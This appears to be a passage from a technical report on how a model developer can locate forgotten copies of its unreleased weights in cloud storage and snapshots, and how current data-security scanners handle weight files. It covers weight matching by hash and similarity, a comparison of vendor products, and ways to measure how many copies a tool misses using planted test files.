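The result is 1 if the two sets of numbers are the same, or differ only in scale, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose b is a plus some change that is unrelated to a. If r is the size of the change relative to the size of a, the formula becomes approximately:

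cos(a, b) ≈ 1 / √(1 + r²)

The table applies this to some assumed changes.

| Candidate | Assumed r | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The same tensor, saved again | 0 | 1 |
| A lightly fine-tuned version | 0.05 | 0.999 |
| A 4-bit version, converted back to ordinary numbers | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| A version after a great deal of further training | 1 | 0.71 |
| A model that someone trained separately | – | Near 0 |

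Unrelated tensors have a similarity of about 1/√n by chance, where n is the number of weights compared. For 10,000 weights, that is 0.01. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore separate related models from unrelated ones by a wide margin, unless further training had changed the model more than in the cases in the table.

For this comparison, the developer can keep just 10,000 consecutive weights from each of a few tensors (20 KB per tensor) and check them against the same positions in the file. Nobody could run the model from these samples. RAND advises developers to limit the number of systems that hold the weights, and a search tool with a full copy of every model would be one more system to protect.

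| Change to the model | Whole-file hash matches | Tensor hashes match | Similarity remains high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Different number of shards | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quantisation | No | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning of all the weights | No | Mostly not | Usually |
| Fine-tuning with a separate adapter | Yes, for the original files | Yes, for the original tensors | Yes, for the original tensors |

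To compare two models' weights, the tool has to match up the corresponding tensors, which is harder if a conversion program has renamed them or reordered their rows. The comparison also can't recognise a new model trained to imitate the old one's answers, because the new weights needn't resemble the old ones. Model-theft researchers have designed fingerprints that withstand deliberate rearrangement, but nobody has tried to disguise a forgotten copy, so a developer can usually begin with the simpler comparison.

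Similarity also helps identify models that the developer built from public ones. If a file closely resembles a public model but its hashes differ, it is probably a modified version. It might be an engineer's experiment or the result of expensive training on private data. Similarity measurements and hashes can't distinguish between the two, so someone has to ask the team that made the file.

### Copies A, C and D

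Copy A, the checkpoint in a readable bucket, easily passes the six-step check. The tool reads about 3 KB from each shard to get the tensor names, the number format and the total of 70 billion parameters. If training continued after the engineer made the copy, its weights differ from the final ones and its hashes won't match the official copy. The headers would still match, and the similarity should be high if the copy comes from late in the run. It could be much lower for a checkpoint from the first few days, so the developer should also keep samples from earlier stages of training.

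Copy C is on a snapshot of a deleted machine's disk. If a scanner can open the snapshot and read its file system, the shards are ordinary files and the same check works. If the scanner can't interpret the file system, it can still read blocks and count bytes. Suppose the disk holds 500 GB, so the 140 GB of weights fill 28% of it. The chance that 20 randomly chosen blocks all miss the weights is:

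(1 − 0.28)^20 ≈ 0.1%

Sampling random blocks works far better here than sampling random files, because the checkpoint takes up a large share of the disk. On a 4 TB disk, the weights would fill only 3.5% of the space, and the scanner would need to read about 130 random blocks for a 99% chance of finding at least one that holds weights. Random blocks can also reveal deleted weights, because a deleted file's contents often stay on the disk until new data overwrites them.

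The developer can then confirm whose weights they are by hashing the blocks and comparing the hashes with those of the official model. File systems commonly store files in 4 KB blocks, so an exact copy of a shard has the same blocks as the official one. The official model has about 34 million blocks, and a list of 8-byte hashes for all of them would take about 270 MB. A single match would be strong evidence if the block holds trained weights. This works for copy C if the evaluation team used the official version and the disk neither has its own encryption nor belongs to a striped set that splits files into pieces smaller than a block.

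Copy D is one compressed archive with a name ending in .dat. A general file identifier would probably report it only as compressed data. If the engineer used TAR and gzip, a common combination, a tool made for this search would read the first 100 KB, detect the gzip signature and decompress that portion. The result begins with a TAR header that contains the name of the first shard, perhaps model-00001-of-00030.safetensors, followed by the shard's header. The tool can also compare one of the first tensors with the official copy, though it may need to decompress more of the archive to reach a suitable one.

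Byte statistics don't help identify copy D until the tool decompresses it. If the engineer had also encrypted the archive, the tool could report only that the file was very large and its contents unreadable.

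## How current products handle weight files

Most DSPM vendors don't document any support for safetensors files, even though software can identify one by reading only a few kilobytes of it. Google's scanner has a category for AI models but doesn't open the files in that category. The products that do read weight files are mostly malicious-code scanners, built to protect companies from other people's models.

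A product may support formats that its public documentation doesn't list, and the vendor can add more at any time. If a format isn't listed, the developer can ask the vendor or upload a test file to find out whether the product recognises it.

### Google's group for AI models

Google Cloud's Sensitive Data Protection offers discovery, which continuously surveys storage and builds a profile of each bucket, and inspection jobs, which search data that the customer selects. Google Cloud presents discovery as a way to find personal information, financial data and credentials. Discovery also reports the kinds of files in each bucket, in groups that Google calls file clusters.

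As of 26 August 2026, Google Cloud's *Supported file types and scanning modes* lists 29 extensions under "AI Models", including .safetensors, .gguf, .ckpt and .pt. All of them are marked "Not scanned at this time".

Google Cloud's group for AI models is fairly new. *Resource*, an API page from July 2024, doesn't list it, but *Class Cluster (3.37.0)*, last updated on 3 June 2026, does. Google warns that file types may move between groups and that discovery may start scanning files it used to skip. Copy A, the checkpoint in a readable bucket, could therefore become eligible for scanning even if the developer does nothing.

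The table applies Google's groups to some likely file names.

| File name | Google's group | What discovery does with it |
|---|---|---|
| model-00001-of-00030.safetensors | AI Models | Doesn't scan it |
| pytorch_model.bin | Executables | Doesn't scan it |
| transfer.dat, a possible name for copy D | Unknown | Doesn't scan it |
| \_\_0_0.distcp, a piece of a distributed checkpoint | Unknown | Doesn't scan it |
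| transfer.tar.gz | Archives | Opens the archive and treats each file inside according to its type |
| config.json | Text | Can scan it as text |

The most serious gap in the AI Models group is that it omits the .bin extension, which many PyTorch checkpoints use. A developer who searched only this group would miss those files. The group also includes files that aren't weights, such as .tfrecords files, which usually hold training data, and .nc files, which scientists use for climate and weather measurements.

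These groups depend mainly, but perhaps not entirely, on file names. Google Cloud's *FileClusterSummary* explains that the tool can derive a file's extension from its name or its contents, so Discovery might recognise some misnamed files. Google doesn't state which formats this applies to, so the developer would need to upload a renamed shard to find out.

For each group of files, Discovery gives a sample of the extensions found and a flag that is true if the group is empty, but it doesn't count the files. For copy A's bucket, the AI Models entry should include "safetensors". A developer could search the profiles of all its buckets for entries like this and compare the results with its registry of weight locations. This might reduce several thousand buckets to a few dozen that someone can check by hand.

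The entry would look the same if the bucket held one small public model instead of 30 shards of an unreleased one. A file count of 30 would hint at a large checkpoint, but the developer would still need the file sizes. The flag is also uncertain for very large buckets, because it stays false when a bucket has more files than discovery can list, even if discovery saw no model files.

Google's scores could lead an administrator away from the checkpoint. Discovery gives a group low sensitivity and risk scores when it hasn't scanned anything in that group. It currently scans nothing in the AI Models group, so an unreleased model gets the lowest score for both. An administrator who starts with the high-risk groups would reach the model last. For a developer, filtering by file type is better than relying on the scores.

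### Lists without weight formats

As of 26 August 2026, Amazon Macie's list of supported formats covers documents, email, text, archives and two formats for large tables. The same list applies to rules that customers write, so a custom rule can't make Macie open a .safetensors file. Whether Macie can analyze a file depends on the file's extension, according to AWS's description of the `unclassifiableObjectSizeInBytes` field.

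Macie's counts of skipped files may be more useful. AWS's *ObjectLevelStatistics* describes a separate figure for objects that Macie can't analyse because of their extension, which excludes those skipped only because of their storage class. The average size of these objects can serve as a rough way to search for weights.

| Skipped files in the bucket | Number | Total size | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
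| Copy A's shards | 30 | 140 GB | 4.7 GB |
| Photographs of 2 MB each | 10,000 | 20 GB | 2 MB |
| Both | 10,030 | 160 GB | 16 MB |
| Copy D | 1 | Over 100 GB | Over 100 GB |

A bucket that holds a checkpoint and little else stands out because its average object size is high. If the shards are mixed in with thousands of photographs, the average is too low to be suspicious, and a collection of videos could easily account for the total size. The developer would then need a full listing of the bucket's objects.

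Microsoft Defender for Cloud's sensitive-data scanner supports 31 file extensions, according to Microsoft's documentation of 23 April 2026. They cover office documents, text, tables and gzip files, but no model weight formats.

Netskope's list, dated 26 August 2026, is much longer. It has hundreds of file types, including WordStar documents, film subtitles and DNA sequences, but not safetensors, GGUF, PyTorch, HDF5, ONNX or NumPy. It does include PMML, a text format used mostly for small statistical models, and Feather, a format for data tables.

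Netskope took this list and its 3,000 to 4,000 built-in classifiers from its data loss prevention product. That explains some of the entries on the list, since even an old word-processor file may contain sensitive text. The classifiers Netskope describes detect such things as passport numbers, blood pressure readings and access keys.

Forcepoint's scanner may be more useful because it records details of every file before it tries to classify any contents. Forcepoint's *Scanning Data Sources*, online on 23 November 2026, says these details include the file's name, type, path, size and last-accessed date. The scanner gives a file the status "Filtered Out" if it doesn't support the file's type, the file is too large, or it couldn't download the file.

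Forcepoint customers can display the recorded details in search results, so someone looking through the filtered files could notice 30 files of about 4.7 GB each with numbered names. Copy D would also appear, as a single very large .dat file. But nothing in Forcepoint's description suggests that the product would flag either copy.

Cyera also lets customers search by file type. Its *Are Your Most Critical Files Protected* describes filters for every type and extension in a company's storage, with examples such as engineering drawings, videos and medical images. A customer could presumably search for .safetensors and find copy A. In another of Cyera's examples, an architecture firm wants to know where its design files are. A model developer's problem is very similar, because both already know their files are valuable and need only the locations.

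Two other vendors publish too little to show how their products handle weight files. Alibaba Cloud stated on 31 May 2026 that its scanner identifies more than 800 file types in 12 categories. None of the categories is specifically for AI models, though weights could be under "data" or "binary". Anyone with a free account can check the full list in the product's console. Varonis describes how its software highlights personal information inside a document but doesn't mention weights.

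Of the features advertised, BigID's is the closest to what a developer needs. Under the heading "Detection of Unmanaged AI Models", BigID says its software can identify large language models saved in unstructured storage and alert users to them. If this works as described, the software would flag copy A as a model file. BigID's announcement attributes the feature to its classification technology but gives no file formats or accuracy figures. A developer would need to run a trial to find out whether the software recognises an unreleased model as reliably as a popular public one, and whether it depends on file names.

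### Why opening the file wouldn't help

Adding .safetensors to a scanner's list of supported types wouldn't be enough to make it recognise weights, because sensitive-data classifiers mostly search for text such as names, card numbers and passwords. Apart from its header, a .safetensors file contains only numbers in binary form. A model may have learned to repeat a customer's name from its training data, but the weight file doesn't store that name as readable characters.

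For example, a search for card numbers will almost certainly find no matches in a file of BF16 weights. Most card numbers have 16 digits, and text files store each digit as a byte between 30 and 39 in hexadecimal. The second byte of a BF16 weight is in that range only if the weight is positive and smaller than about 0.0005. In a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, that is true of about 1% of them. A false match would need about eight of these small weights in a row, and their first bytes would all have to be digits too. The chance of finding one anywhere in 140 GB of weights with that standard deviation is far below one in a trillion.

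Shorter patterns would occasionally match by accident. Five digits in a row, the format of a US ZIP code, should appear a few hundred times in the same 140 GB. A scanner with a loose rule might report the file as a list of addresses. The report would lead someone to the file, but because the label is wrong, that person might dismiss it as a false alarm.

The scanner needs a rule that describes weight files. Many products let customers add rules for their own kinds of data, such as employee numbers. Such a rule could match the regular text in a safetensors header, but only if the scanner opens the file.

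### Custom rules that might find weights

Google's inspection jobs may be able to search the contents of weight files. When a job finds a file in a bucket whose type it doesn't recognise, by default it converts the contents to text and searches them. Discovery skips such files. Google's list of file types for inspection doesn't include .safetensors, so a job would probably read a .safetensors file as text.

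A developer could set up the search as follows.

1. Create an inspection job for the buckets to be searched.
2. Add a custom rule for the field that gives each tensor's position in the file. This pattern would match it:

`"data_offsets"\s*:\s*\[\d+,\s*\d+\]`

3. Limit the job to the first 100 KB of each file, starting from the top.
4. Check that the job doesn't exclude .safetensors, .bin or .dat files. Google suggests that customers exclude files it doesn't recognise, so an administrator may already have done this.

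If each shard of copy A describes 24 tensors, the pattern should match 24 times in the shard's first few kilobytes. The pattern requires two numbers after the field name, so it would ignore most program code and manuals that mention "data_offsets". For a million files, the job would read at most 100 GB, while a full scan of a large developer's storage would read a petabyte or more.

Google also lets customers sample from a random position in each file, but in a 4.7 GB shard with a 3 KB header, a random starting point would fall inside the header only about once in 1.6 million tries. Google warns of a similar problem with Avro, a table format that also needs its header. If the sample misses the header, the tool may fall back to reading the table as text.

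Google doesn't describe using inspection jobs to find weights, so the developer needs to test this method before relying on it. The job might handle .safetensors files differently because Google's discovery software already associates that extension with AI models. The conversion to text might also go wrong, since the header sits between eight bytes of binary data and billions more bytes of it. Google warns that reading files this way affects the quality of detection. The developer could check both possibilities at little cost by inspecting a small .safetensors file in a test bucket.

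The same rule should work on a safetensors file renamed to .bin or .dat, because Google's inspection list doesn't include those extensions either. It wouldn't work on copy D, because compression has scrambled the header. PyTorch files would need a separate rule that looks for a name such as "data.pkl", which the current format usually stores as plain text near the beginning of the file. That rule would fail if Google identified the file as a ZIP archive first.

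Macie, Defender for Cloud and Netskope don't list .safetensors, but all three list JSON. When Hugging Face's software splits a model into shards, it normally saves a small index file called model.safetensors.index.json beside them. The index's "weight_map" field records which shard holds each tensor, and there is usually a "total_size" field that gives the combined size of the tensors in bytes. A custom rule could look for these fields without opening the weight files.

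A rule that searches for "weight_map" would also match public models. A rule that searches for the total size of the developer's own model would be more selective. That number is 140000000000 in the running example, but a real model's total would be less round and therefore less likely to appear by chance. The rule could also find fine-tuned versions, which usually have the same total because they have the same number of parameters.

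This method also needs testing, and it fails if the engineer copied only the shards and not the index, because the rule then has nothing to match. The scanner also has to select that one small index file from everything else in the bucket. A developer using Macie can make this more likely by running a targeted scan of JSON files instead of waiting for its automatic sampling.

Netskope lists file names among the signals it uses to classify data and allows custom patterns. The simplest rule would match names ending in "-of-00030.safetensors". But Netskope doesn't say whether its software applies custom patterns to the names of files whose types it doesn't support.

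### Inventories of AI models

Some vendors sell a separate module for AI security posture management (AI-SPM). It lists the AI models, services and pipelines in a company's cloud accounts and checks them for security problems. A developer might expect this module to find forgotten weights even if the vendor's DSPM scanner can't.

Wiz is the most explicit about storage. It announced that its inventory detects models "in formats such as PyTorch and Tensorflow" on virtual machines and in buckets, which would cover a PyTorch version of copy A. The announcement doesn't mention safetensors, and Wiz's detailed documentation on model scanning requires a login, so a developer should ask for the current list of formats during a trial.

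Wiz's main concern is that companies download models from public sites without knowing whether the models are safe. One of its examples is a misconfigured Azure storage account where Microsoft kept models and training data. Anyone could write to the account without logging in, and Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have replaced the models with malicious ones. An open account might also let outsiders copy a company's unreleased models, but Wiz doesn't discuss that danger in this example.

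Wiz's risk ranking would also put a forgotten checkpoint near the bottom. Wiz's *AI Inventory* recommends prioritizing models that outsiders can reach over the internet or that have access to sensitive data. It contrasts a customer-facing service with a small internal model on a private network. A checkpoint in a private bucket isn't running, so it has no internet address and can't read data. It is therefore harmless by these criteria, even though a thief could run it elsewhere.

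Orca Security's *AI Security*, online on 27 August 2026, claims to inventory "every model, pipeline, training dataset, and AI package" in a customer's environment. It doesn't name any file formats or explain whether "every model" includes models that nobody is running. It warns that attackers can steal model parameters, but it only describes finding sensitive data in training files and doesn't describe treating the parameters as sensitive.

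AWS documents its inventory in more detail. *AI Inventory in Security Hub*, online on 19 July 2026, separates models that AWS hosts as a service from those that customers run themselves. For the second group, Security Hub searches only cloud machines and container images, not buckets, so it would miss copies A, B and D.

Even on a machine, Security Hub searches only the default download folders of Hugging Face's software and Ollama, plus any folders the customer adds. If the evaluation team behind copy C kept its shards in /scratch/eval, Security Hub would have missed them while the machine was still running, unless somebody had added that folder. Now that only a snapshot remains, Security Hub has no machine to search.

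Security Hub also labels each model with an identifier based on its public name, such as the name of a Llama model on Hugging Face. This helps a company find every machine that runs the same public model. An unreleased model has no public name, and AWS doesn't explain what label it would get. It might not appear at all, because Security Hub shows only models detected with high enough confidence. Security Hub doesn't currently raise findings about models that customers run themselves, so someone would have to check the inventory.

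### Scanners for malicious models

Model scanners open weight files, usually to find malicious code, which is a particular danger in pickle files.

Microsoft Defender for Cloud has a model file scanner in preview. Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)*, as it appeared online on 15 June 2026, lists safetensors, GGUF, ONNX, HDF5 and several other supported formats. The scanner looks for malware, unsafe operations and exposed secrets such as passwords. It runs once a week and accepts files of up to 10 GB, which is enough for copy A's shards.

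Microsoft's scanner covers only models in Azure Machine Learning, the company's service for building and managing models, so it misses a checkpoint in an ordinary storage container. The scanner also doesn't support workspaces that use a private link, a setting that keeps traffic off the public internet. A careful developer is likely to use that setting for unreleased models, so the scanner may be unavailable for the most valuable weights.

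Defender for Cloud's scanner for ordinary storage containers doesn't list safetensors, and its other scanner, which does, doesn't read those containers. Microsoft may be able to close this gap more easily than a vendor with no software for weight files, though it hasn't announced plans to do so.

Palo Alto Networks' scanner can read models in ordinary storage buckets. *Local Scan AI Models Directly from Cloud Storages*, from January 2026, describes a software kit that works with the three big clouds' object storage and two kinds of model repository. Supported formats include safetensors, PyTorch and NumPy. The scan uses the customer's own login details, and the files don't have to leave the customer's systems.

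The user has to specify which model this scan examines. That suits an engineer checking a model before using it, but nobody will specify a checkpoint that everyone has forgotten. A developer could write a script that lists the organization's buckets, picks out large files and passes each one to the scanner. The script would then do most of the discovery, and the six-step check for safetensors files would be a simpler way than the scanner to confirm the results.

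The kit also deletes its temporary files after a scan. If it stops before then, part of an unreleased model might remain on the scanning machine as another forgotten copy, so the developer should check for leftover files after a failed scan.

JFrog, whose Artifactory product stores software packages, has a scanner that recognises 24 file extensions for models, including .safetensors, .gguf and .bin, which Google groups with executables. But the scanner covers only files in Artifactory, where people usually put a model deliberately. It checks for malicious code only in models that it handles as Hugging Face packages, and only identifies the others.

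Safetensors files may get less attention from these products because they are safer to load. Wiz's announcement says the company scans for risks in "unsafe model formats", and Wiz's *AI model security scanning* advises companies to choose safetensors over pickle. This advice helps them avoid malicious code, but a thief can use stolen weights in either format. If a developer follows the advice, a malware scanner will probably find nothing to report in copy A, even if it opens all 30 shards.

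Weight files are technically easy to recognise. AIROM, an open-source program that inventories AI components, identifies safetensors, GGUF, PyTorch and several other weight formats from their opening bytes and headers. A developer could probably run it on a restored disk. It can't replace a DSPM product, which also has to connect to thousands of data stores and report who can access them.

### Whether a product can tell whose weights they are

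None of these vendors documents a feature for identifying a company's own unreleased weights and marking them as sensitive. BigID's alert is the nearest equivalent, but it appears to cover any large language model. If engineers have downloaded 400 public models and forgotten five copies of their employer's own model, the alert could appear 405 times. The company would then have to compare hashes or samples of the weights to find its five copies.

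Several products can help identify who is responsible for a model file. Forcepoint's records have fields for the data owner and department, and AWS shows which account and machine a model is on. Wiz recommends tagging each model with the responsible team's name so that alerts reach the right people. But an engineer who forgot about a copy probably didn't tag it, and a tag on the official copy doesn't help if the engineer uploaded the duplicate separately. Knowing the team would make a follow-up much faster, but it wouldn't show whether the file was an unreleased model or a public one.

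Wiz also advises companies to keep a register of every "production-grade" model and to plan for the theft of weights. This is sensible, but a mid-training checkpoint isn't production-grade, so a company could follow the advice carefully and still have no record of copy A.

The table shows what each vendor documents. "Not stated" means that the public description doesn't settle the question.

| Product | Date of documentation | Is the weight format named? | Does it open the file? | Does it raise a finding? | Can it tell the developer's weights from public ones? |
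|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, discovery | 26 August 2026 | Yes, including safetensors | No | No, but it shows the extension | No |
| Google Cloud, inspection job | 26 August 2026 | No | Probably, as text | Only with a custom rule, untested | No |
| AWS Macie | 26 August 2026 | No | No | No, but it counts skipped files | No |
| Microsoft Defender, sensitive data | 23 April 2026 | No | Not a supported type | Not stated | Not stated |
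| Netskope | 26 August 2026 | No | Not a supported type | Not stated | Not stated |
| Forcepoint | 23 November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but it records name and size | Not stated; has a data-owner field |
| Alibaba Cloud | 31 May 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| BigID | Undated | Names language models, not formats | Not stated | Yes, an alert | Not stated |
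| Cyera | Undated | No, but customers can filter by extension | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Wiz | Undated | PyTorch and TensorFlow | Yes, for unsafe formats | For malicious behaviour | Not stated; relies on tags for team names |
| Orca Security | 27 August 2026 | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| AWS Security Hub | 19 July 2026 | Names Hugging Face and Ollama models | Not stated | No, for models that customers run | Partly, through public names |
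| Microsoft model scanner | 15 June 2026 | Yes, including safetensors | Yes, in Azure Machine Learning | For malware, unsafe operations and secrets | Not stated |
| Palo Alto Networks model scanner | January 2026 | Yes, including safetensors | Yes, if the user selects it | For security problems in the model | Not stated |
| JFrog | Undated | Yes, including safetensors | Yes, in Artifactory | For malicious Hugging Face models | Not stated |

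## How many copies are missed, and how to test it

None of the vendors discussed so far publishes the share of forgotten weight files that its tool finds. A developer can estimate that share for its own accounts, but it has to count copies at each step of a scan, because a single accuracy figure usually describes only one step.

### The share found as a chain

A copy counts as opened here if the tool reads any part of one of its files, and a file that the tool never lists counts as unopened. The share of copies found is:

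P(found) = P(reached) × P(opened | reached) × P(recognised | opened) × P(reported | recognised)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(opened | reached) is the share of reached copies that the tool opened. Suppose a developer has 100 forgotten copies. The tool reaches 80, opens 40 of those, recognises 30 and reports 27. The four rates are 80%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and their product is 27%.

Each step's pass rate has to be measured on the copies that passed the previous step. Multiplying four rates measured on all the copies can give a badly wrong answer, because the same copies tend to fail at several steps. Suppose half the copies are ordinary shards in connected buckets and would pass all four steps, while the other half are encrypted archives on old snapshots and would fail all four. The pass rate at every step is then 50%, and multiplying gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%, but the tool finds half the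 copies.

Multiplying the two fractions can also overestimate how many copies a tool finds. If a tool can reach half the copies and could recognise half, the estimate is a quarter. But if all the copies it could recognise are in accounts it can't reach, it finds none.

The table applies the chain to Amazon Macie and the five copies in the running example.

| Copy | First step at which Macie loses it |
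|---|---|
| A | Opening |
| B | Opening |
| C | Reaching |
| D | Opening |
| E | Reaching |

Macie reaches three of the five copies but opens none of them, so a better classifier alone wouldn't help. Even if AWS changed Macie to open every file it reaches, it could find at most three. These proportions aren't an estimate for a real developer, whose forgotten copies might nearly all resemble copy A or copy C.

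### Reported and silent misses

Some misses leave a record that a developer can follow up. Forcepoint gives each file one of four outcomes: Classified, Pending, Filtered Out or Not Classified. "Not Classified" means an error occurred, and files can remain Pending if a scan stops early. A developer could list the files with any outcome except Classified and check the largest ones by hand.

Macie counts the objects it skips in each bucket, as defined in AWS's *unclassifiableObjectCount*. Copy A adds 30 to this count and copy D adds one. Macie also gives a bucket a score of −1, labelled "Classification error", if errors meant it couldn't analyse any of the bucket's objects. AWS says one possible cause is an encryption key that Macie isn't allowed to use. A bucket would presumably lose that label once Macie read one small settings file, so a bucket without the label may still hold many unread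 files.

Some misses leave no record. An account that isn't connected to the tool doesn't appear in its results, and a file that the tool didn't sample may look the same as one it read and found harmless. Orca Security warns in a buyer's guide that when a classifier can't open a format, the lack of findings "reads exactly like clean data". The company recommends asking vendors for an explicit "unparsed" status that customers can count.

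Failing to recognise an opened file can be even more misleading. If a tool opens a shard, searches it for personal data and finds none, it may record a successful scan, and someone who checks only the skipped files would miss the shard.

With Macie, copies A and D and the archived form of copy B are reported misses, although nothing identifies them as models. Copies C and E are silent misses, and the deleted form of copy B probably is too. A developer can find some silent misses by using records from outside the tool. For example, it could compare the accounts on its cloud invoices with those the tool scans to find any that nobody connected.

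### What the published accuracy figures measure

Vendors often quote precision, the share of a tool's findings that are correct. Cyera claims 95% precision for its classifier without explaining how it measured this, and Cyera's *Enriched Classification* gives 98% for one customer, the car retailer Carvana. Precision doesn't show how much a tool misses. Orca Security's guide repeats an example from Google in which a document contains ten street addresses. A scan reports five, of which four are real, so precision is 80%, but recall, the share of real addresses found, is 40%.

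Other vendor evidence is similarly limited. Palo Alto Networks says its classifiers recognise several kinds of data with accuracy above 95%. These include intellectual property, but that label is too broad to show that the figure applies to weights. CrowdStrike's *AI-Powered Classifications for Unstructured Cloud Data* (2026) compares two scans of one medical report. Rules found six of nine medical items, and the company's language model found all nine. Because the comparison covers only one document, it can't establish a miss rate.

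IBM paid the testing company Tolly for a more formal evaluation of its data-discovery software. Tolly's *Sensitive Data Discovery and Classification at Scale* (2024) reports 98.6% accuracy on a database table, where the software missed 532 of 38,000 cells of personal data, and 100% accuracy on 200 small text files in a single folder. In both tests, the engineers first gave the software a reference set of known data to guide its search. A developer looking for forgotten weights could supply a similar reference for its official models, but only if the tool accepts one for binary files.

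Tolly's separate speed test shows how much data an accuracy figure can leave out. Of the about 970 GB of files in the test, 820 GB were files the software didn't support. IBM supplied the files, and Tolly didn't review them in depth. Another Tolly report, sponsored by the data-security company comforte, has the same title and the same 98.6% figure for a product with a very similar name. The two reports may describe the same software, so a buyer shouldn't count them as independent confirmation.

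Forrester's *What To Know When Evaluating Sensitive Data Discovery And Classification Solutions* notes that such claims of 95% or more are common and advises buyers to run a trial on their own types of data. The accompanying 2026 comparison scores products on 15 criteria for the current product and seven for strategy. Forrester considers coverage of data sources "less of a worry" with modern products. That may be true of common business storage, but a developer with parallel file systems and orphaned snapshots has more reason to worry.

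Independent researchers have found much lower recall than the vendors' figures might suggest. Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, labelled 2,061 table columns by hand. They report 94% recall for their own method and 63% for what they call commercial tools, which were Google Cloud's data loss prevention service and Microsoft's open-source Presidio. They set Google's service to report only matches it rated at least "Likely", and a lower threshold might have found more.

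Results also vary widely between tools and types of data. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive items, while GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, found 74%. In clinical text, Amazon's service found 97% of dates but 41% of ages, according to *Can Zero-Shot Commercial APIs Deliver Regulatory-Grade Clinical Text DeIdentification?* (2025).

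The closest comparison for weight files may be a test of tools that look for passwords and access keys in source code. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, ran nine of these tools on 818 code repositories. Recall ranged from 17% to 88%. Some tools missed secrets because they skipped whole file types. One ignored HTML files to reduce false alarms, although HTML was among the five file types with the most real secrets. A DSPM tool that skips .safetensors files would miss weights stored in that format for the same reason.

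None of these tests used model weights, and there appears to be no published test of a DSPM tool on weight files. The figures for personal data are not a substitute. Most of the tests gave a tool text or tables that it could read, so they measured whether it recognized data it had already opened. Many tools miss a weight file earlier, because they fail to reach or open it, and even a perfect recognition score doesn't measure how often that happens.

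A tool that misses 1.4% of the values in a customer table will still flag the table because it finds the rest. But the 30 shards of copy A all have the same format, so a tool that can't recognise one will probably miss them all.

### Planting test files

A developer can measure a tool's miss rate in its own systems by planting harmless weight files and counting how many the tool fails to report. Golani (2026), writing for the DSPM vendor Sentra in *False Positives Are Killing Your DSPM Program*, similarly advises buyers to test products on labelled data and count what the products miss.

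Grünewald and Schurbert (2022), in *Scalable Discovery and Continuous Inventory of Personal Data at Rest*, ran a small test of this kind. They put three sets of personal data, each with 5,000 values, into newly created cloud storage. Google's scanner found only the IP addresses, Macie found only the full names, and neither found the Twitter names. The researchers pointed each scanner at the right bucket and turned off Google's sampling, so they mainly tested whether the scanners could recognize the data. A test for forgotten weights should leave the tool on its normal settings and let it find the store itself.

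The developer could run the test as follows.

1. Make the seeds, as the planted files are called here. A short program can fill tensors with random numbers and save them with the same software that the developer uses for real checkpoints. The numbers should follow a normal distribution with a small spread, so that the files resemble trained weights and not encrypted data. Nobody could get a useful model from these files, so a leak would do no harm.
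2. Use realistic names and sizes. A 5 MB file could pass a size limit that excludes a 4.7 GB shard. Thirty full copies of the example model would take 4.2 TB and cost about $84 a month at two cents per gigabyte.
3. Put the seeds where engineers might leave real copies, including archive storage, old object versions, snapshots and compressed archives. Someone who doesn't run the DSPM tool should choose the locations and keep a private list of them, so that nobody adjusts the tool to find the seeds and the developer can delete them all afterwards.
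4. Wait before counting. Some tools give new files priority, so a seed planted yesterday may be easier to find than a checkpoint from last year. Cloud storage normally records the upload date, and the developer can't backdate it.
5. Count only the seeds for which the tool raises a finding that would make a person suspect a model.
6. Trace each missed seed to the first step that it failed. This gives the developer its own values for the four rates in the chain.

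A tool that compares files with the developer's official models won't match test files filled with random tensors unless the developer adds those files to the reference list. Somebody in charge of incident response should also know about the test, because an alert could otherwise start a real investigation.

One or two seeds are enough to start. If the tool misses a plain copy of the shards in a connected bucket, the developer already knows the tool has a serious gap. A larger test is useful once the tool passes this first one.

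Finding every seed doesn't prove that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all n seeds is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the tool finds every seeded copy, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 9.5% with 30 seeds and 4.9% with 60. For n seeds, the bound is about 3/n, which gives 10% and 5%. The bound rises quickly if the tool misses even a few seeds.

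| Seeds missed | Upper bound with 30 seeds | Upper bound with 60 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 15% | 7.7% |
| 3 | 24% | 12% |

If a tool misses one of 30 planted seeds, its estimated miss rate is about 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026), which concerns software bugs, recommends testing until the upper bound, not just the estimate, falls below the risk the tester will tolerate. A developer can use the same rule to decide how many seeds to plant.

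These bounds apply to real copies only if the seeds resemble them. Thirty seeds in connected buckets provide no evidence about whether the tool finds copies in snapshots. The seeds also need to be spread across separate locations. If all 30 are in one bucket, the tool may find them all because somebody connected that account, and the test is then closer to one trial than to 30.

Spreading 60 seeds evenly over five kinds of store leaves 12 in each. If the tool finds all 12 on snapshots, the upper bound on the miss rate for snapshots alone is still 22%. The developer may want to plant more seeds in the kinds of store where it expects most forgotten copies. It can plant seeds in a partner's account only if the partner agrees, and it can't plant any in an account it doesn't know about.

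### Estimating the total from two tools

Seeds measure how well a tool performs, but not how many real copies exist. A developer can estimate that number by running two tools separately and comparing the real copies they find. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose a DSPM tool finds 40 forgotten copies and the developer's own script finds 30, with 24 copies on both lists. The script found 24 of the DSPM tool's 40 copies, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the copies that exist, then its 30 finds imply a total of 50:

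40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different copies, so an estimated four remain unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about six copies in either direction.

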